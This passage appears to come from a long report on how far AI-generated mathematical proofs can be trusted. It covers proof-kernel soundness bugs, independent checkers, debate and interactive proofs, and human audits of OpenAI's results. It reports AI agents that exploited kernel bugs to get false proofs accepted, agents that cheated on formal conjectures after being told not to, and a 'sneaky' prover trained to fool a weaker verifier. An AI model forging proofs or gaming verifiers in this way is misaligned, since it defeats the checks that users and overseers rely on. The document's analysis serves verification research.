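| The unchecked parameter in the Collatz "disproof" (Lean 4.32.2, 28 July) | Lean's kernel | Only with an up-to-date second kernel |
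| Propositions not recognised as such (Lean 4.33.0, 10 August) | Lean's kernel | Only with a second kernel |
| Two meanings for one string operation (reported by Trail of Bits in September) | Lean's compiled code | Yes, from the list of axioms |
| Seven bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6 | Rocq's kernel | No, because Comparator reads only Lean |

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted. Comparator was safe because it passes the kernel only exported data.

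The third bug was that the kernel sometimes failed to recognise which types are propositions. It has to recognise them because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must prevent definitions from distinguishing between those proofs. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, lists the fix as one of twelve kernel changes. Five of the twelve fixed soundness bugs, including the first two in the table. Two of those five bugs could get past Comparator if the user ran no external checker.

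The Lean Language Reference, in *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), describes three more soundness issues from September, found through adversarial testing with AI. OpenAI had reported them, and one of its agents used one of them to prove `False` in two different ways, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026).

The fault behind the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was outside the kernel. Lean has a low-level function that extracts part of a string of characters. When the starting position is astronomically large, the function's logical definition correctly gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Trail of Bits proved the first result from the definition and the second by running the compiled code, then combined them to get a contradiction. The proof's list of axioms contained a fourth entry for the compiled calculation, so an oracle that permits only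 the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

Rocq users need a second checker for their own system, and it helps only if it doesn't repeat the kernel's mistakes.

### Two checkers and one determined search

Running two kernels seems to make a wrong acceptance extremely unlikely. Suppose each accepts one in a thousand flawed proofs. If their failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, and only one flawed proof in a million passes both. The general formula is

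P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails).

The second factor can be much larger than B's ordinary failure rate. For instance, lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its handling of inductive types is a port of the original code. For proofs that exploited that bug, the second factor was 1, so running lean4lean as well would not have caught them.

Even if failures are independent, a component that keeps trying can get a forged proof accepted. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A component rewarded for acceptance also learns from its rejected attempts, so its later attempts are no longer random. It may look for a proof that exploits both kernels at once, as the Collatz disproof did.

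For such a search, the share of flawed proofs that pass matters less than whether the search can find a usable bug in each kernel. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 20% chance of finding one in each kernel within a month. If the two searches succeed independently and the bugs can be combined, the chance of fooling both kernels is 4%, far more than one in a million.

Breitner's hypothesis makes the figure worse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is strong enough to find such bugs at all. If it is, it has a 40% chance of success with each kernel, and otherwise it has none. The overall chance for each kernel is still 20%, but the chance for both rises to 8%, because success with one is evidence that the model is strong. With a third kernel, the chance of success with all three would be 3.2%, compared with 0.8% if the successes were independent.

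A second kernel still makes forgery harder. A forger can combine bugs in the two kernels only if each kernel also accepts the rest of the proof, including the exploit aimed at the other kernel. The Collatz disproof met this condition because Lean's kernel ignored the place where the other exploit sat. Many other pairs of bugs will be harder to combine.

How much these faults matter in practice depends on how often AI systems try to get around the rules. According to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, Google DeepMind found that 14% of the agents it set to work on formal conjectures cheated after being told not to.

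### Small kernels, inert files and many implementations

The oldest defence is a kernel small enough for people to read in full. Lean's kernel is harder to keep small than some others because its logic includes inductive types, and the rules for nesting them are complicated. Breitner's project translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms, which a verified kernel for a simpler logic could then check. The translation adds work, but the simpler kernel would catch translation errors if it checked the result against the original definitions.

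An inert export, the data-only file that Comparator reads, protects against a different group of bugs, those that depend on running an attacker's code. An attacker can still put a malformed proof in the file. If a proof looks suspicious, an investigator can load the same data into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it without running the proof author's code. But if the program that writes the export gets a definition wrong, the error may affect every kernel that reads it.

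Many kernels now exist. Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers, written in languages that include Rust, Haskell, C#, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. In the round under way in late November, the test suite had 97 invalid proofs. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted none, and the other nine each accepted between one and six.

Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, which involves nested inductive types. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs of versions of the same program, so probably only four distinct programs failed. Even four programs making the same mistake is a reason not to treat each checker's result as independent evidence. One of the six was written entirely by Claude Code. *Lean Kernel Arena's Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepted two of the invalid proofs.

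A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone can download most of the tests and developers use them to find and fix their mistakes. The suite therefore shows whether a checker avoids known errors, but not whether it has others that a search for exploits could find.

Running an extra kernel takes little time. Lean's official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, by the arena's standardised measure. The fastest checker that accepted no invalid proofs needs 63 seconds. An oracle could easily run several kernels on every answer, and it should choose kernels that differ in authors and code, not just in name.

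### Checkers with correctness proofs

Testing can find bugs in a checker but can't show that none are left. Some programmers therefore prove that their checker is correct, usually by showing that every proof it accepts follows the written rules of the logic.

For Rocq, *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* verifies a fairly efficient checker against a specification of the system's underlying rules. The work also revealed that the official checker rejected something it should have accepted, and the developers then fixed the fault. For Lean, Mario Carneiro and others are verifying lean4lean. Nested inductive types, where the Collatz bug was, are among the last parts they have yet to formalise.

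Two other Lean checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have correctness proofs. In the arena, neither accepted any of the 97 invalid proofs. Each rejected 94 of them and declined the other three. Each accepted 144 of the 150 valid proofs and declined the other six.

A correctness proof leaves several things to trust, starting with the logic. A proof in Lean that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts a proof of `False` would also prove that logic consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a proof can exist only if the logic is inconsistent. So a correctness proof has to use a stronger theory, assume consistency, cover only part of the logic, or show only that the checker follows the logic's rules.

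For some theorems, the user only needs the logic to be consistent. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and Lean could confirm this by trying every pair of smaller primes. A Lean proof of the conjecture would then contradict that calculation, so if the logic is consistent and such a proof exists, the conjecture is true. This argument doesn't work for the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, because no finite calculation could refute that claim. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains that such claims need the logic to be sound, which is a stronger condition.

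Mathematicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after adding an axiom that there are infinitely many sets of a certain very large size. A contradiction in Lean's rules would therefore mean that this extended set theory is contradictory too, whereas the bugs found in 2026 were programming mistakes.

The second thing to trust is whatever checked the correctness proof. If Lean's kernel checked it, a bug in the kernel could have let a faulty proof through. Checking the same proof with other kernels can reduce this risk. The arena's valid test files include a 669-megabyte file, con-leche, which presumably contains the checker and its correctness proof. nanoda accepts this file.

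Finally, the proof describes a program, and a computer has to run that program faithfully. con-leche is written in Lean, so its users rely on Lean's compiler and runtime system, while users of con-ron rely on a Rust compiler. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified compression program with random inputs revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the program's correctness proof did not cover.

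A good correctness proof states such assumptions openly. *Keel (2026)* presents a verified checker for proofs that accompany small programs loaded into Linux. Its theorems about the checker use only Lean's three standard axioms. To connect them to the C code that runs, the proof adds two more axioms, about external functions and embedded machine code, so anyone attacking or auditing Keel knows to look there first.

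### The dispute over how far to trust a kernel

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and reuse. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply that argument to OpenAI's 722 papers. One of their objections is that machine checking only moves the need for trust from the proof to the software, including the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system beneath it. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on how a compiler can hide malicious code that nobody would find by reading the program's source.

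Their main evidence is the bugs of 2026. They object to a claim on Lean's home page that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", and contrast it with the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", a phrase they attribute to Terence Tao. The article they cite for the phrase has the same title as Hales's article about the Lean theorem prover, so the phrase may be Hales's. They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one undetected false result enters a shared library and makes every statement provable for those who build on it.

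De Moura had given his answer months earlier in the Collatz postmortem, where he called the fault "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". He argued that checking with an independent kernel still works because the disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He added that users must keep both programs up to date.

De Moura is right about the two bugs. DeMillo and Lipton write that nanoda failed because of "shared architectural blind spots", but nanoda did check the place that Lean's kernel missed. Their description fits lean4lean much better. The source they cite for the episode is dated June 2026, a month before Kumar published the disproof. They also say a mathematician has to trust the language model's reasoning, but a kernel exists so that nobody has to trust whatever produced the proof.

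However, de Moura's claim that independent checking "still works" is too optimistic. Someone who followed the advice to use two kernels, but had last updated nanoda a week earlier, would have accepted a disproof of a famous conjecture. Whether the fault was in the theory or in the code makes no difference to that user. DeMillo and Lipton are also right that "absolute correctness" is too much to promise. Thompson's problem is less severe when the kernels are written in different languages and built by different compilers, but the check still depends on working hardware and a correct export.

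A library that accepts new results without rechecking the old ones risks collapse. But a kernel bug doesn't invalidate proofs that don't rely on it, and anyone can rerun the old proofs after a fix. Lean 4.35.0, which came after all the fixes described here, accepts Mathlib, as do 24 of the other checkers in the arena, so there is no sign that Mathlib depends on any of the known bugs. An oracle should keep the exported file of every proof it relies on, record which versions checked it, and rerun the check whenever someone fixes a soundness bug.

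The remaining disagreement is about how long a forgery could survive. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, by Max and Thomas, predicts more soundness bugs and more AI systems that exploit them. Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and attract the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers who then take 48 hours or more to find that it is flawed. The bet also covers subtle errors in the statement.

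Max expects this to happen because training by trial and error reliably produces models that cheat, and proving theorems in Lean is an attractive task for such training. He points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company found all its reported bugs by deliberate testing or some turned up when a model cheated during training. Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that manipulate Lean code, expects the experts to win. He argues that exploits tend to be brittle, and that Lean lets investigators look at a suspicious definition in so many ways that one of them will probably reveal the exploit.

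Thomas's argument is persuasive for a claimed proof of a famous conjecture, because many experts will examine such a proof. It is much weaker for an oracle that answers thousands of ordinary questions a day, because nobody will check most of those proofs after the kernels accept them.

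## When the user cannot follow the proof

A kernel can check only formal proofs, and an oracle may not have one. Suppose an engineer asks whether a control system can ever become unstable, and the oracle answers no, with 200 pages of analysis in English. The engineer can follow perhaps ten pages, a specialist would need months for the rest, and an automatic grader would sometimes accept a flawed argument.

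Computer scientists have studied this situation since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier tests a much stronger prover by asking questions the prover cannot predict. The verifier does not need to follow how the prover found its answer.

### Testing a total with two random numbers

A good example is the *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. Let

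g(x, y) = x + 2xy,

and suppose the prover claims that the values of g add up to 4 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. This is true, since the four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3. Here the verifier could simply add them, but a formula with 50 variables would have about a quadrillion values.

Both sides work modulo 101, which means that they keep only remainders on division by 101. That loses nothing here, because four values between 0 and 3 can't add up to more than 12. The protocol then runs like this:

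1. The prover adds up g over y only, leaves the first variable open as X, and sends the result, 4X.
2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which matches the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and computes 4 × 5 = 20. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
4. The prover sends 5 + 10Y, which is g(5, Y).
5. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20, as required.
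6. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, for which the prover's formula gives 75. It computes g(5, 7) = 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 75 itself, and accepts.

The verifier has evaluated g only once, at a point that was not even part of the original sum.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 5. It can't send 4X, because the verifier would get 4 in step 2. It has to send a false formula, such as 5X, which passes because 0 + 5 = 5. But at X = 5 this gives 25 instead of the true value, 20, so the prover has to justify a second false claim. It can send 5 + 15Y, which passes because 5 + 20 = 25. At Y = 7 that formula gives 110, which is 9 modulo 101, but the verifier's own calculation gives 75, so the verifier rejects the claim.

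The prover could have been lucky if the verifier had picked 0. The lines 5X and 4X agree at X = 0, so the prover's next claim would have been true and it could have answered honestly from then on. The verifier rejects any message with a higher power of the variable than g has, so every message in this example is a straight line. Two different lines agree for at most one of the 101 possible numbers. A prover with a false total therefore gets lucky in a given round with probability at most 1/101, and in at least one of the two rounds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

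For v variables with exponents of at most d, and a prime p in place of 101, the bound is vd/p. With 50 variables, exponents up to 3 and a prime near 10¹⁸, the bound is about 1.5 in 10¹⁶. The verifier reads 50 short formulas and evaluates g once.

This protocol can also check how many solutions a logical formula has. For variables that are 0 or 1, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and "and" becomes multiplication. The sum over all combinations of values is the number of solutions, which is 3 for "a or b". A total of 0 proves that the formula has no solution, without a 200-terabyte proof file.

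This requires a lot of computation from the prover, which has to compute sums over all the variables that are still open. No known method could compute these sums for the colouring problem with 7,825 numbers, even though a solver settled the question in two days. Also in 1990, Adi Shamir showed that, in principle, every question a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, has an interactive proof with a fast verifier.

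### What the theory needs and prose lacks

Sum-check works because a polynomial that is wrong at even one point is wrong at almost every point, so checking a random point nearly always reveals the error. In a prose proof, by contrast, just one of 10,000 steps can be false, and a reader who checks 20 steps at random has a 0.2% chance of finding it.

The claim also has to be exact enough to turn into arithmetic, and the verifier has to do the final calculation correctly. A step like "The general case follows by a standard argument" cannot be evaluated at X = 5, and its validity may depend on which standard argument the author meant.

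In 1992 computer scientists proved that anyone can rewrite a formal proof in a longer form where any error shows up in many places. A verifier can then catch a false claim with probability at least 1/2 by reading only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols. But this requires a formal proof, and a user who has one can usually just check it with a proof assistant's kernel.

### Debate

If the verifier can't find the weak point by random sampling, a second model might find it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this approach, called *debate*, in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides which one has won.

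Suppose one model gives €500,000 as the total of 1,024 invoices and a second model disputes it. The first model must then give a total for each half of the invoices, and the judge checks that the two add up to €500,000. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half's total must be wrong too, and the second model picks a half whose total is wrong. After ten such rounds, the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge can look up. If the first model's totals are all correct, it wins whichever halves the second model picks.

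Irving and colleagues showed that a fast judge who reads one model's written argument can confirm answers that have a short certificate. If the judge instead watches a debate with perfect play, it can confirm everything in Shamir's much larger class. In their first experiment, the judge had to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. It recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

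Perfect play is a strong assumption. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the main difficulty in 2020, after trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater can argue for a false claim in 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, without knowing which one. The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step either, and can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic of a correct proof would say the same thing, so the judge can't tell which critic is honest.

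Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since studied how much the honest model must compute. In 2023 they designed debates that an honest model can win with a moderate amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power. The honest model must be able to carry out its argument as an explicit step-by-step computation. In 2025 they designed a protocol without this requirement, in which one model breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The honest model then needs only about as much computing as its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these estimates.

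Long proofs can easily break that condition. If a theorem needs 500 lemmas and each is independently 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 61%. At 99.8% each, a difference no judge can reliably detect, the chance falls to 37%.

Experiments with language models suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that only the debaters could read, though the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges got 88% of the answers right with debate and 60% without it, while model judges got 76% and 48%. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues included mathematics problems, where the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no hidden text. Judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser who had to argue for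 a randomly assigned answer, but they did not consistently do better than when they answered alone.

Nothing in mathematical prose can settle a dispute the way a genuine quotation can. A builder could get a similar result by formalising only the step that the two models disagree about and having a kernel check it. That would work when the models can narrow the dispute to one step, but they can't do this when a proof has one bad step among 100 plausible ones.

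### Training a model to be checkable

Another approach is to train the prover to write answers that a weaker reader can judge. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced *prover–verifier games* to do this in 2021. They proved that some versions of the game have an equilibrium in which the answers the verifier accepts are reliable, but training is not guaranteed to reach it.

In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI set up such a game with school word problems. A small model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A large model learned to write solutions the small model would accept, correct ones in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The small model then trained on both kinds, and the cycle repeated.

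The team tried this game because, when they trained a model only to get right answers, people with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions. During the game, people got better at judging the helpful model's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky model's, so the training also produced a model that was better at fooling them. The game also needs problems with known answers, and gains in readability on school problems may not carry over to research.

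*Self-proving models*, which Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum described in 2024, come with a much stronger guarantee. The model gives an answer and must then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct. The program is sound for every input, so it almost never accepts a wrong answer, however badly the training goes. The only open question is how often the model can prove its correct answers.

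They tested the idea on greatest common divisors, where the proof consists of the Bézout coefficients described earlier. An ordinary small language model got 99.8% of the divisors right but gave no evidence for them. After training on examples of accepted proofs, a model could prove 60.3% of its answers. Further training on the verifier's verdicts raised this to 78.3%, and examples that spelled out the intermediate steps raised it to 96.0%. That last model was right on 98.6% of questions, so on about 2.6% the user would have to discard a right answer because its proof failed.

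Euclid's algorithm does the same job perfectly, so the experiment is useful only as a demonstration. The method also needs a verification program for the kind of question being asked. For most research mathematics, the only such program is a proof assistant's kernel, so the user again needs a formal proof.

### Eighteen reports on ten proofs

Without a guarantee that a proof is correct, people have to read it. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in fields from coding theory to quantum information. A model had found the arguments, people had written them up with its help, and the model had then formalised the main results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reports that reviewers had written on the write-up's ten chapters by 27 August.

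No confirmed error in a main result remains in these reports. How reassuring this is depends on the chapter. For Chapter 1, a reviewer recalculated the central constant, about 0.6044, and got the same value, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 have only one report each. The Sienickis also organised the review project and wrote part of it, so they were summarising evidence they had helped to produce, as they acknowledge.

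The most serious objection was wrong. Reviewers auditing Chapter 6, on quantum information, reported that a condition in one lemma was reversed, and their objection would have supported a counterexample. But they had worked from text extracted from the PDF by a program that dropped the bar over one symbol, which changed the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. They withdrew the objection when they looked at the typeset page. Here the checker made the same kind of mistake as reading 2⁶⁷ − 1 as 2⁶⁶.

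Chapter 8 proves an inequality that Ehrhart conjectured about the volume of convex bodies. Neither reviewer found an error, but one asked for minor changes and the other asked for a major revision because several passages of analysis were too compressed to check. That objection still stands, and the Sienickis call this "verification incomplete", which is more useful to a reader than an average of the two verdicts would be.

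Reviewers of Chapter 5 accepted the proofs but wanted a clearer distinction between OpenAI's new constructions and the established methods it had used. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports harsher complaints about the batch's academic rigour.

Within weeks, other mathematicians had also built on some of the results. How much support this gives depends on how the new theorem is related to the old one:

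| Result | Later work | What the later work supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 3: a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate | Two papers construct new examples from the same mechanism | The mechanism, though neither paper checks the chapter line by line |
| Chapter 4: Connes's rigidity conjecture is false | Zhou's separate counterexample | The conjecture is false, but Zhou gives one pair of groups and OpenAI claims an infinite family |
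| Chapter 7: finding a nearly closest grid point is hard | Song's stronger theorem | The conclusion, if the definitions match |
| Chapter 8: Ehrhart's inequality | Liu's study of when the two sides are equal | A neighbouring question, so the compressed passages still need checking |

Chapter 7 has the strongest support. OpenAI showed that it is hard to find a grid point whose distance is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible, where n is the number of dimensions. Song claims in a preprint that the same is true for factors up to almost n^(1/8). For a million dimensions, these factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. If Song's result is correct, OpenAI's conclusion holds even if its own proof has a gap, because any point within a factor of 1.04 is also within a factor of 5.6. Zhou's and Liu's results are independent of OpenAI's project, but both of them used AI systems.

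All ten main results have Lean proofs with no placeholders, according to the repository's own data. Those proofs specify Lean 4.32.0, which had the two kernel bugs that developers fixed in late July. A user who relies on the results should therefore rerun the check with a current version.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September OpenAI announced a much bigger result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems is whether a smooth flow can ever reach infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found a proof that it can. They took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 formalising the proof in Lean.

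In the theorem, a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest in motion. The force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time, and the fluid's energy stays finite, yet its top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that the theorem holds for every positive viscosity and that nobody had published a refereed check by 12 September.

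Mathematicians soon believed the result but could hardly read the paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the Lean code compiled, so "the community seems to have the consensus that it is correct". He says the 166-page manuscript "is not written for humans". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, calls it terribly written.

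Two mathematicians at Fudan University then rewrote the argument for human readers, in two papers, claiming no new mathematics of their own. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain the second half:

1. Start with a spinning vortex that shrinks and speeds up. Whenever the time left until the breakdown falls by a factor of 100, a lower bound on its top speed rises slightly more than tenfold.
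2. This vortex doesn't quite satisfy the equations. A term is left over in a ring around the axis, and it becomes infinite at the end. Calling it an outside force would break the rules, because the force has to be smooth.
3. Add small, rapid ripples inside the ring. Their velocity averages to zero, but the momentum they carry doesn't, because it depends on products of velocities. The average of cos t is 0, for example, while the average of cos² t is 1/2. With the right amplitudes, this average momentum cancels the leftover term.
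4. The ripples leave smaller errors, which further ripples and adjustments reduce. Repeating this makes the remainder vanish faster than any power of the vortex's size, so it can serve as a smooth force.

The corrections all stay inside the ring, so the speed outside it still grows without limit. Lei and Ren also simplified parts of the argument. For instance, they reconstruct the pressure once per cycle of corrections, while OpenAI's proof does so several times. If readers can change a proof without breaking it, that is good evidence that they have understood it.

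The Lean proof does not show that the 166 pages are right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in which they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The bad proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The kernel accepted it, although the English proof was still wrong.

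Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the Lean version uses five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different argument and reaches a different bound on the pressure. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong.

The first mismatch looks harmless. The lemma is about smooth functions, which have derivatives of every order. The paper's count also seems right. When one splits the function into waves, four extra derivatives make the waves of frequency k shrink like 1/k⁴. The lemma's operation weakens this to 1/k³, which still has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. But someone had to work this out by hand, because the kernel did not check the paper's version.

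Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve, because resolving an ambiguity can require the answer to an undecidable question. Their argument applies to a method that would work for every text. A mathematician can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI answered the right question. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, by Howlett, explains that version C of the official problem allows an outside force, while most experts care about a fluid without one. On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago says in the article that OpenAI's proof settles the question as the Clay Institute posed it, but leaves the most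 important question about the equations open.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reads OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company doubts whether its result qualifies. The official wording gives little support for that, since version C allows this kind of force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the wording, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was thrilled. He called Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story for developing the strategy of building a suitable force.

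### The 722 manuscripts

A month later OpenAI released 722 AI-written math papers, more than anyone could read. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, arranged in 372 groups.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. The Xena post found that around 38 of 290 Lean theorems did not state their paper's main theorem. If the two counts cover the same results, only a little over a third of the main results have a matching Lean proof.

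An unchecked error in one paper can spread to others that rely on it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript's construction. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Infobae, outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit.

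The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. That isn't an error rate, because some revisions were minor and hardly anyone had read the other manuscripts. According to Infobae, Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Knowing about these failures would help a reader judge an unformalised manuscript, since the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on how often the model is right.

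Specialists have made little progress so far. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have released the formally verified manuscripts first.

In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and being told that the result was "a serious hallucination". This answer is weak evidence against the result, because a model that can't follow a proof will often reject it and will sometimes accept a bad one.

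Later work has settled at least one claim in OpenAI's collection without anyone vouching for the manuscript. The collection reportedly includes a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November rules out all zeros with real part greater than 1/2, so the claim is true whether or not OpenAI's argument works.

### Knowing that and knowing why

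Mathematicians had this argument long before language models. Many were unhappy with the 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

Terence Tao argued similarly in 2007 that mathematical quality has many dimensions, and that the best work belongs to a larger story that leads to further mathematics. Certainty is only one of those dimensions. Consistent with this view, he wrote a "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample even though anyone could confirm it by expanding a determinant.

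In NPR's report, James Maynard of Oxford says of the Navier–Stokes problem that "it was about the human understanding behind it". Others, such as Michael Douglas of Harvard, are more enthusiastic about the results themselves. According to Infobae, Douglas said that the release of the 722 manuscripts began "a new era" for mathematics.

The structure of the formal proofs gives some support to the complaint that they teach little. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib, which people wrote mostly by hand. A good lemma shortens a proof because the author proves it once and uses it several times. In OpenAI's projects, 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The projects achieved 31% of the shortening that reuse would have allowed, compared with 73% in Mathlib.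 Automatic tactics account for part of that gap. Among proofs that used none, the figures were 55% and 86%.

A proof with few reusable parts can still be certain, and for some users that is enough. The engineer with the control system needs to know only whether that exact system is stable. If a kernel accepts the proof and the formal statement describes the right system, the engineer can build it without knowing why it is stable.

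But suppose the engineer later replaces a motor. The theorem doesn't cover the new system, though someone who understood the proof could see which properties of the old motor it relied on. The Navier–Stokes result is a similar case. The Lean proof established that a fluid can break down when a force acts on it. Three mathematicians had to study how the method worked to find out whether it would also work without the force.

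That sort of study takes far longer than producing the proof. The agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, at a cost NPR estimates at $6–10 million. Lei and Ren finished the second part of their account in November, two months after the announcement. That part alone runs to more than 100 pages and covers half of one proof. Most of the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released in October still have no one studying them in this way.

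## Passing results on to the rest of an AI system

An oracle's answer often goes first to a language model, which writes the reply or decides what the system does next. An answer that was right when it left the oracle can be wrong or misleading by the time it reaches the user.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system whether a robot arm is stable, meaning that any wobble dies away by itself. The data sheet gives two constants for the motor and its load, a = 2 and b = 4, and the controller's gain is 20. In a standard simplified model, every wobble dies away if all solutions s of

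s³ + (a + b)s² + ab·s + 20 = 0

have a negative real part. By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, this happens for positive a and b exactly when (a + b) × ab is more than 20. Here it is 6 × 8 = 48, so the answer is yes. If each constant may be up to 10% off, the product is still at least 5.4 × 6.48, or about 35, so the answer is still yes.

The calling model could copy a number wrongly, leave out the 10%, or present a rough estimate as a proof. It could also apply the result to an arm whose controller reacts 0.3 seconds late. The equation assumes no delay, and with these constants the arm becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 0.26 seconds.

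### What models do with a tool's output

Copying errors are common when a result exists in two forms. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, gave language models a chemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions. The simulator wrote each result to a report, and a model could request a second file with more digits. In one run the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and answered 2.750.

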